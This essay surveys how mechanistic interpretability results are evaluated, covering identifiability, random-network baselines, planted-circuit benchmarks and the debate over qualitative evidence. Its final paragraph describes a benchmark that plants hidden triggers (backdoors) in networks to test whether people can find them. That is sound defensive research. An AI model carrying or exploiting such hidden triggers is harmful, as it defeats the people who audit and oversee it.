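An ImageNet team could check its system's answers against labels that people had already written. Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a network in the same way, which may be why interpretability results were so hard to compare. The argument goes like this:

1. Scoring an explanation requires a correct explanation to compare it with.
2. A network's weights determine everything it does, but they are not an explanation that a person can understand.
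3. No other source supplies the correct explanation.
4. Researchers therefore couldn't score explanations, and without scores they couldn't measure progress.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. At the lowest level, a description of a network lists its weights and the multiplications the hardware performs. Researchers know essentially all of that, so a statement about weights is hard to dispute. At a higher level, a description gives the algorithm, which includes the properties of the input the network represents and what it does with them. An explanation at that level is much shorter than the list of weights, but being short isn't enough, since a zip file is also shorter than the original document and is no easier to understand.

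### Perfect access to the network

Interpretability researchers lack a source of correct answers, even though they can read every activation exactly, repeat any experiment with identical results and change any number inside the network. Researchers in other fields can't do this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to being a physicist who can see and move every particle, or a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell. They conclude that networks are still hard to understand, because someone can know every part of a system without knowing how the whole works.

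A footnote to the biologist comparison cites a well-known test of this idea, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers, and studied it as if it were a brain. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong, as its "behaviours". When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have called the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors", but a transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game. Other standard methods from neuroscience also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

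Ablation may work better on neural networks than on chips, since training adapts a network's parts to its tasks, while a chip runs whatever program somebody loads. But the study is good evidence that a sensible-looking experiment can produce a misleading explanation even with complete access to the system. Jonas and Kording could tell the methods had failed only because the engineers who designed the chip knew how it worked.

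Perfect access does provide correct answers to narrower questions. If an explanation predicts that disabling a certain attention head will make a model answer "John" instead of "Mary", researchers can disable the head and check whether it does. They can therefore score an explanation by its predictions without having the correct explanation, as faithfulness scores for circuits already do. This means the first step of the argument is too strong.

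One difficulty is that researchers have to agree on which predictions to test, and the circuit papers tested different ones. Another is that two quite different explanations may make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. They argue that a network contains a single idealised explanation for researchers to match. Experiments on very small networks suggest that the usual tests may not be able to identify it.

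### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine its value. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, however precisely you measure the total. Data can similarly fail to determine which explanation is correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If B is ablated by setting it to 0, the output is still correct for every input, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. B alone is also perfectly faithful, as are A and B together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

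Other experiments can distinguish between these explanations. When the input is 0 and A is forced to be 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Better experiments can therefore narrow down the explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will do so.

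In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit a real trained network. They chose one small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

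They searched in two ways, which correspond to two common strategies in mechanistic interpretability:

- Starting from circuits, they deleted every possible set of components and kept the circuits that still got every answer right. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
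- Starting from algorithms, they took two candidate ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. To check a match, they swapped activations between inputs and saw whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one when it started from algorithms.

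These numbers overstate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so an explanation has to match the network on only a few cases. The count of 85 also treats circuits that differ by a single connection as distinct. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, which suggests that more demanding behaviour has fewer possible explanations.

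The problem persisted in the one larger network they tried, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. There is a hint of it in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit was at least as faithful as their full one.

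If incompatible explanations of a network can all score 100%, a high score doesn't show that a researcher has found out how the network works, which is what many papers in mechanistic interpretability claimed. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants to predict or control the network. The engineer could use whichever explanation is convenient, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

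### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

The two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues describe show how hard such a conflict can be to settle. Both studied a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, on a task that mathematicians understand completely. There are 120 ways to shuffle five items. The network receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Mathematicians call this group composition, where a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can test the network on every input.

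Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network uses matrices, which are square tables of numbers. One can assign a 4 × 4 matrix to each shuffle in such a way that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their account, the network:

1. looks up the matrices of the two input shuffles;
2. multiplies them in its hidden layer;
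3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest for the correct answer, because undoing it puts every item back where it started.

They had substantial evidence for the theory. Two patterns it predicted, one from the 4 × 4 matrices and one from a simpler rule about odd and even shuffles, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the 4 × 4 product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

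Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of odd and even shuffles. On their account, the neurons detect simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether item 1 ends up in place 5. A neuron can do this by adding two numbers. The first number encodes the place where the first shuffle puts item 1, as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The second encodes the place from which the second shuffle moves an item to place 5, using the same values with the signs reversed. The numbers cancel only if the two places match, in which case item 1 ends up in place 5. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of item and place, and together they identify the shuffle. The set of shuffles that share such a fact is an example of a coset.

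To test this, Stander and colleagues intervened on 128 trained networks. If the numbers only have to cancel, reversing both signs shouldn't reduce accuracy, and it stayed at 100%. Reversing only one sign cut it to 0%. The neurons in these networks normally output zero when their sum is negative. When the researchers made them output the sum's absolute value instead, the networks did even better than before. The researchers say the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

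They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices, such as the output scores, fitted their account equally well. For these 4 × 4 matrices, the total on the diagonal is one less than the number of items that the correct answer and the candidate put in the same place. A network that counted matching items would therefore rank the candidates in the same order as one that multiplied matrices, so the ranking cannot show which method a network uses.

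Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and each shuffle rearranges the arrows among themselves. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a full circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The values of a neuron built from the arrows come from a single family of matrices, the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed, and are the same for all the shuffles in a coset, the property Stander and colleagues noticed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to either input has both properties only if it has the arrow structure.

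Both earlier papers had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The new account also showed why networks in the first paper learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another. The rarer family needs at least ten arrows, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues scored explanations of a network without knowing the correct one. They asked whether an explanation could help a computer program prove that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly, faster than by testing every input. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network, checks that version quickly and calculates how much the real network can differ from it. A good explanation lets the program prove a high share in a short time.

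Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were almost always right. With their own arrow explanation, the program took 0.75 seconds, but the accuracy it guaranteed averaged only 50.4%, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. With the coset explanation, it was zero for every network. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks on which the arrow explanation had done badly, they found that many didn't have the structure it described. In the 55 networks where they found no such mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

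The method gives a number, and it exposed gaps in its inventors' own explanation. A high number is more convincing than a low one because researchers have to translate the explanation into a program by hand. A poor translation can produce a zero even if much of the explanation is right, as it was for the coset account.

The interventions that had favoured the coset account were weaker evidence than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where they knew that account couldn't hold and got results in the same direction. Knowing the right answer to all 14,400 questions hadn't helped researchers either, because complete knowledge of a task doesn't reveal how a network performs it.

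### Explanations of untrained networks

Researchers can at least try a method on a null baseline, where there is nothing to find. In a classic example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots without correcting for the number of tests that some were bound to pass by chance.

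A network with random weights is the equivalent of the salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects evidence that many methods give plausible explanations of such networks. Besides the saliency maps that changed little when the weights were randomised, it cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained language models, and others showing that methods for matching algorithms to networks can find matches in random networks.

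The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read some property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's activations. Researchers often take a successful probe as a sign that the network has learned about the property. The experiments compared probes trained on BERT with probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT classified reviews much better than chance, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer.

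A probe can classify reviews well from a random network's activations because the network preserves differences between words. "Awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which ones go with bad reviews. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that BERT's training put it there.

Some findings survived comparison with randomised models, but in a weaker form. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT than on its random copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160M. The numbers the model assigns to words before any processing already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random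 ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. So the model learns something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The paper's main proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take (a circuit or a probe, for instance) and how they measure its errors. The score of an explanation e is then

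L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer that e gives),

where D is the chosen measure of error. They would also report how uncertain the result is, and test it against alternatives such as random networks. If they run the same method on B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (B + 1).

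With 100 random networks, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the real one. If seven do, p is 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none matches, and for most methods the test doesn't require training a new model.

Readers could directly compare the scores of two papers that made the same three choices, and could see immediately when the choices differed. Under the proposal, researchers could still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but they would have to disclose the choice. The proposal also can't make an unidentifiable explanation identifiable. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers would be expected to report all of them instead of picking one.

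One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better ones will fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many fixes so far, such as limiting probe complexity or adding random baselines, have been statistical remedies that researchers reinvented case by case. That seems right, although even a wrong explanation can beat a random-network baseline.

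Comparing a method's results with those from a random network requires no ground truth. Researchers were already doing this with probes in 2018, the year of the first randomisation tests for saliency maps. The absence of ground truth therefore can't explain why a check that takes so little effort did not become routine.

### Networks with a known circuit

Jonas and Kording could check their findings against a correct answer because engineers had designed the chip they studied. Interpretability researchers can do the same by building networks whose workings they already know.

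Tracr, the compiler behind some of Miller and colleagues' test networks, has made this possible since 2023, because the program it compiles specifies the circuit. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *INTERPBENCH* (2024) that a compiled network looks little like a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it never packs several features into the same neurons. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these peculiarities.

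InterpBench is their attempt at something more natural. It is a collection of 86 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each trained to follow a known circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The researchers assign each step of the program to a part of the network, then train the network on three goals at once:

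- It should give the right answers.
- When they replace the activation of a part inside the circuit with its activation on another input, the output should change exactly as it would if they made the same replacement in the program.
- When they do the same to a part outside the circuit, the output should not change.

The third goal is new. Without it, networks got the right answers and passed the replacement test, but parts that were supposed to be idle still affected the output. Adding it made this effect small. The resulting networks also resembled ordinary ones more closely than Tracr's did, in the spread of their weights and in how they responded when a circuit-finding algorithm pruned them.

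Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. A method's score was, in effect, the chance that it would rank a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. ACDC, the algorithm that automates patching experiments, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two methods. A faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did not differ significantly from ACDC, while the version without integrated gradients did poorly.

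The field had lacked results like this, in which several methods were tested on the same networks against a known answer and the difference between them was too large to be chance. The result also shows that ground truth was possible to obtain, though laborious, and nobody had supplied it in a realistic form until 2024.

When the researchers tested the networks by setting activations to zero (zero ablation) instead of replacing them, parts outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore be an imperfect ground truth, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Miller and colleagues had found the same ambiguity in Tracr's networks.

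A larger concern is that methods that succeed on planted circuits may fail on ordinary models. Each InterpBench network is tiny and performs one task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues suggest treating the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large ones. But gradient-based methods might be an exception, because training left the InterpBench networks with unusually small gradients, which may have made these methods perform worse than they would on ordinary models.

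InterpBench's training also discourages redundant routes to the answer, one of the hardest features of real networks, because it penalises any part outside the planted circuit that affects the output. GPT-2 small has such routes, including its backup name movers. A method could find every planted circuit in InterpBench and still miss redundant routes in a real network.

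## The lack of a shared paradigm and the case for qualitative evidence

Researchers can score an explanation against a circuit planted in a model, but only after someone has decided that a circuit is the right kind of explanation. A rejected loan applicant, a doctor and a neuroscientist might all want something other than a circuit. If researchers disagreed about what explanations were for, they would have disagreed about how to measure them even with perfect ground truth.

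### One word, several purposes

The disagreement was already visible in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which noted that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton concluded from the literature that the word had no settled meaning. Researchers wanted interpretability for at least five reasons: trust, causality, transferability (whether a model will still work in new conditions), informativeness and fairness.

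One of Lipton's examples shows how different these are. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The prediction was accurate because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. Lipton did not propose tests for the five motives, so the last column below shows only one way to quantify each for a model like this.

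| Motive | What a hospital might want from an explanation | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | To know when to rely on the model | Share of the model's errors that doctors catch |
| Causality | Ideas about what makes pneumonia fatal | Share of those ideas that hold up in experiments |
| Transferability | A warning that the model will fail in new conditions | How well readers predict its error rate after a change |
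| Informativeness | Help with a treatment decision | Improvement in doctors' decisions |
| Fairness | Grounds for contesting a decision | Share of deliberately planted biases that auditors find |

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, "The model lowers the risk score for asthma" is worthless as a medical idea, since asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, but it is an excellent warning about using the model in an emergency room.

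Lipton found that claims about which models are interpretable also depend on what the word means. Many papers said that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results, were more interpretable than neural networks. That is true if "interpretable" means that researchers understand the training procedure. If it means that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of inputs may be less interpretable than a compact network.

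Lipton also pointed out that, under all five motives, people ask for an explanation when they care about something the usual score for a model leaves out. That score is calculated from only the model's predictions and the correct labels. It leaves out, for example, whether a hiring algorithm is ethical and legal as well as good at finding productive staff. People therefore tend to turn to interpretability when they don't already have a measure of what they care about, so anyone who designs a metric for explanations has to start from a goal that other people have struggled to formalise.

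### Three levels of evaluation

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluation still relied on people knowing interpretability when they saw it. Counting the items a model uses did not necessarily allow a meaningful comparison. Suppose one model bases its decisions on five inputs, while another compares each new case with five typical ones. Both get a complexity score of five, but a typical case can contain much more information than a single input, so equal scores don't show that the models are equally complex.

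They sorted evaluations into three levels, starting with the most realistic:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real users doing a real task. If software gives students hints on their homework, researchers measure the students' later test scores. An important baseline is how much explanations written by people would have helped.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which ordinary volunteers can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
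- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate after somebody had shown, with human participants, that the type of model was interpretable.

Their main rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. A team that says its explanations help doctors should test them on doctors, and a team that has only made a model smaller should claim no more than that. The rule guards against exaggeration but doesn't make papers comparable, because one team can follow it and report test scores while another follows it and reports model sizes.

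To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, a program could look for hidden similarities between tasks and predict which methods would suit a new one. This was a workable plan for a comparable measure eight years before the first shared leaderboards for circuits, but they acknowledged that each cell would require an expensive experiment. Klein and colleagues later compared saliency methods in a similar way, using 17 methods and 20 metrics, but a computer could calculate every metric, so the results did not show which metrics mattered to users.

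### Competing schools

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that most sciences go through a period without agreement on fundamentals. In the early eighteenth century, for example, some electrical experimenters took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and dismissed repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought repulsion was just as basic as attraction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each group could explain its favourite effects but struggled to explain some of the others.

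Several experimenters who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade other experimenters of his theory, although it still couldn't account for every case of electrical repulsion. After that, according to Kuhn, researchers studying electricity stopped repeating the same arguments about fundamentals and took up more precise and specialised work.

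Kuhn called a model achievement of this kind a paradigm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and scientists judge the solutions against it. A field without one has little opportunity for collective progress, and even a single school progresses slowly because its members spend much of their energy arguing with other schools.

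Two papers that called interpretability pre-paradigmatic disagreed about whether one of its main objects of study was real. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) listed the belief that networks happen to learn human concepts among the misconceptions in explainable AI (XAI). They argued that removing a neuron that seems to represent wings may hardly change how a network classifies birds.

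Researchers who agreed on what to study could still disagree on how to measure it. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used automated scores to show that its features were more interpretable than neurons. A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues drew the same conclusion about their own features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but they relied mainly on Anthropic's blinded rater and 14-point rubric, so readers could not tell which paper's features were better.

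Kuhn's account only partly explains why interpretability lacked comparable measures of progress. Lipton noted in 2016 that nobody understood why the usual procedures for training deep networks worked so well, yet by then the ImageNet challenge had been tracking progress in image classification for six years. Researchers in image classification had agreed on a task without an agreed theory of deep learning. Interpretability researchers could likewise have agreed on a task for one narrow purpose, such as finding a planted fault, without first settling whether features exist.

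### Small claims that can be wrong

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) applied Kuhn's description to interpretability and quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying, "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

Olah and colleagues saw two common proposals for evaluating interpretability research. Researchers trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those who studied how people use computers tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it and testing them.

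*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reads Lipton as treating interpretability as something people construct for their own purposes, rather than as a description of an independent reality. Olah and colleagues have a different idea of what an explanation is, as well as a different test for it. In their view, a claim about a circuit is true or false whether or not it is useful to anyone. They thought researchers had fallen back on usefulness partly because it is hard to say anything both precise and true about a whole network.

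Olah and colleagues therefore recommended starting with small circuits. Someone who understands how a few neurons detect a curve should be able to predict what will happen when they edit the connections, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that such claims cover much less than claims about a whole model, but hoped that researchers could eventually build the larger claims out of smaller ones.

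That hope depended partly on another of their proposals, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If this is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and a discovery in one model would help them understand the next, but if it is mostly false, they would have to start again with every important model. The evidence in 2020 was, by their own description, anecdotal. It consisted of curve detectors and a few other simple features seen in several image classifiers.

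Falsifiability is a good standard for a single claim, and the seven arguments for curve detectors show a serious effort to meet it. But it doesn't provide a scale for measuring progress. There is no obvious way to add up successful tests on fifty small circuits, or to decide whether they outweigh a partial success on one large circuit. Later circuit studies also made falsifiable claims, but their results were still hard to compare because each team chose its own tests.

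### The argument for looking first

By 2024, some researchers saw the shortage of quantitative results as a fault to correct. That March, Olah and Jermyn replied in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a field this young should expect to rely heavily on qualitative results. They thought qualitative and quantitative work often helped each other, but objected to treating a result as second-rate because it lacks a number.

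Supporters of qualitative evidence began by pointing out that a single number can hide important differences. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets with almost the same averages, spreads and correlation, but they look different on a graph. One is a loose cloud around a line, one is a smooth curve, and the other two are each distorted by a single stray point. Similarly, the average faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit had hidden how unevenly the circuit performed.

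A metric can also be measured carefully and still not track the property it is supposed to represent. Olah and Jermyn had seen papers define a metric, assert that it corresponded to some interesting property, and then measure it carefully, with error bars. They compared this to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, which copies the outward forms of research.

Olah and Jermyn's third point was that a single number can help choose between two hypotheses but contains too little information to suggest a new one. Physicists can design an experiment to decide between general relativity and a rival theory because they have good reason to think the truth is one of a few known options. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain why the Sun shines would not have had nuclear physics among the options. Olah and Jermyn thought interpretability was in that earlier physicist's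 position, since researchers still disagreed about whether to describe networks in terms of features at all.

This is partly right, but even a single number can show that a hypothesis is incomplete. The standard account of the induction circuit got a low causal scrubbing score, which did not identify what the account had left out but led Redwood's researchers to look for it.

Olah and Jermyn's last argument was that some observations need no statistics because they are too intricate to be noise. They used the term "signal of structure" for structure in the observations that could only have come from the object under study, not from the measuring process or any other source. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, the pattern was too regular to be noise and too complex to be a flaw in the lens. It would have been convincing even if he had first looked at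 hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn put the connections between curve detectors in the same category, along with DeepDream, a technique that alters a photograph to strengthen a network's activations and often fills it with animal faces.

### A penalty that improved the numbers

Olah and Jermyn's best evidence that metrics mislead came from their own team. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had described the case a month earlier.

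To keep the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder low, researchers commonly add an L1 penalty, which rises in proportion to each feature's activation. This has a side effect. Shrinking any activation reduces the penalty, so the autoencoder learns to make even its useful features weaker than they should be. Jermyn and three colleagues tried replacing it with

penalty = (A ÷ B) × tanh(B × x),

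where x is the feature's activation, A and B are constants, and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off. With both constants set to 1, an activation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, as it would under L1. Raising an activation from 5 to 6 adds 1 to the L1 penalty but less than 0.0001 to the tanh penalty. The new penalty therefore still discourages weak activations and leaves strong ones almost alone.

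The team judged the result by two standard measures: L0, the average number of features active at once (lower is better), and loss recovered, how much of the network's performance survives when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activations (higher is better). Autoencoders with the tanh penalty achieved a better combination of the two, often by a wide margin.

But their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers eventually traced this to features that were active far too often, some more than 10% of the time. A feature that responds to one token in ten is unlikely to represent anything as specific as DNA sequences or legal language.

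L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so it can't show whether those features are specific or vague. An autoencoder with 2,000 features that are each active on 1% of tokens has an L0 of 20, and so does one with 200 features that are each active on 10% of tokens. The first might have mostly specific features and the second mostly vague ones.

The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several changes to the autoencoder, but could not fix the problem. They put the idea aside, though someone looking only at the two metrics would have adopted it.

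This example strongly supports inspecting what is measured, but it gives weaker support for delaying measurement. Inspection revealed the fault, but another measurement, the frequency of each feature, helped explain it. A team that routinely reported those frequencies might have noticed the fault sooner. The tanh penalty was also not a complete dead end, since a later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used one in a different autoencoder design.

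The team also kept using summary numbers when it needed to compare many training runs. A month after the essay, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues acknowledged in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that they had no gold standard for the quality of a sparse autoencoder. They used the training loss, which combines the error in reproducing the activations with the L1 penalty, and called it a useful proxy.

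### How much a striking pattern proves

A year before the essay, Stephen Casper had objected that reasoning from appearances treats hypotheses as conclusions. If a visualisation of a neuron looks like dogs, he argued, "this is a dog neuron" is a reasonable guess. Checking that photographs of dogs activate the neuron makes the guess more likely, but the evidence is still too weak, since the neuron could be doing something more complicated that happens to involve dogs. Casper wanted researchers to use the interpretation, for example by ablating the neuron and running a further experiment.

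Casper also worried that judging methods by intuition would favour those that explain simple mechanisms, because people grasp such explanations easily, and those that look good in their best cases. Finding a dangerous fault in a complicated model requires a method that works on average, or even in the worst case.

Olah and Jermyn agreed that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their defence of it was only that a striking pattern shows that something is there, and they conceded that people could still argue about what the pattern between curve detectors means. Casper's objection applies to the next step, when a researcher names the pattern, and most of the disputes over neurons and circuits were about that step.

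Even the narrower claim needs care, because structure can come from somewhere other than the network. Olah and Jermyn themselves raised this problem with saliency maps. Some methods produce striking, detailed images that mostly reflect the photograph, so the detail is not evidence about the network. They said a researcher would need some other argument or experiment. Adebayo and colleagues had already supplied one, a randomisation test, which works best when researchers measure how much the maps change.

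The BERT experiment is a harder case for defenders of qualitative evidence. The patterns that annotators found in a neuron's top sentences were real, but they changed with the dataset. A researcher with only one dataset could have correctly ruled out chance and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron. It is hard to show that a pattern "cannot have come from another source", and examining the same pattern more closely won't do it.

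### Waiting for the microscope

Both *Zoom In* and the 2024 essay compared interpretability to early microscopy. According to Olah and colleagues, the microscope languished as a scientific instrument for about fifty years, until Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. They suspected that interpretability researchers were anxious about seeming too qualitative, and noted that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. Olah and Jermyn added that the discovery took many decades to lead to quantitative tools, such as counting white blood cells in cancer research.

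This history is good evidence that a discovery can be important before anyone can measure it, but not that measuring sooner would have done harm. Microscopy progressed slowly for fifty years before Hooke's drawings, and nobody suggests that too much measurement caused the delay.

Olah and colleagues' essay also describes an error in early cell theory. In 1839, more than 170 years after *Micrographia*, the biologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, survive in modern biology. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a bold claim can be valuable even if it proves false. But Schwann was wrong about how cells form even though he was right that they exist, and most explanations of neural networks are also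 claims about how something works, so they could be wrong in the same way.

Kuhn's history also suggests that even rich descriptions leave out whatever the observer considers irrelevant. Early descriptions of electrical experiments rarely mention that bits of chaff, after being drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounce off again. The observers took the bounce for a mechanical effect and left it out, although repulsion later proved essential to electrical theory. A fixed procedure that records every result can preserve an anomaly until someone can explain it.

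The biggest difference between the two cases is how easily researchers can run experiments. An interpretability researcher can switch off one part of a small network and rerun it under identical conditions in seconds, while Hooke could not do the equivalent with a cell. The field's immaturity is a reason not to expect a single score for understanding, since researchers did not yet know what such a score should measure. It is a much weaker reason to leave out checks that do not depend on a theory, such as running the method on an untrained network, asking a second person to label the neurons or trying another dataset.

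### Benchmarks with a stated purpose

Freiesleben and König reached a different conclusion from the same diagnosis. By their description, researchers who publish a new explanation method typically call models black boxes, say that explanations are needed for trust or some other reason, present the mathematics, show attractive images, and then win on a benchmark they created themselves. In their view, a benchmark needs ground truth, which explanations generally lack.

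Freiesleben and König saw two honest responses: researchers could give up benchmarks and evaluate explanations qualitatively, or they could decide what an explanation was for and measure how well it served that purpose, which restores a kind of ground truth. Parts of the field had instead produced benchmarks that Freiesleben and König called advertising space. These researchers defined formal properties without much justification, designed methods to optimise them, and then used the same properties to score other people's methods, which were often built for quite different uses.

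Loan decisions show why the purpose of an explanation matters. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. If the applicant wants to know what to do next, the explanation should leave out age, because the applicant can't change it. If the applicant wants to challenge the decision, age may be the most important factor to include, since it could be evidence of discrimination. A benchmark that rewards explanations for mentioning age would suit the second applicant and penalise a method designed for the first.

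Once researchers have decided what a method is for, it is often clear how to test it. If a method is meant to help developers find bugs, researchers can study whether developers find more of them. If two methods estimate the same property of a model, researchers can compare their accuracy and speed without human participants. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark along these lines in 2023. They planted 12 hidden triggers in networks and tested whether people shown the output of nine visualisation methods could pick out the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even the better methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average. Because the researchers had planted the triggers, they knew the correct answers, and the score measured something that an engineer would care about.

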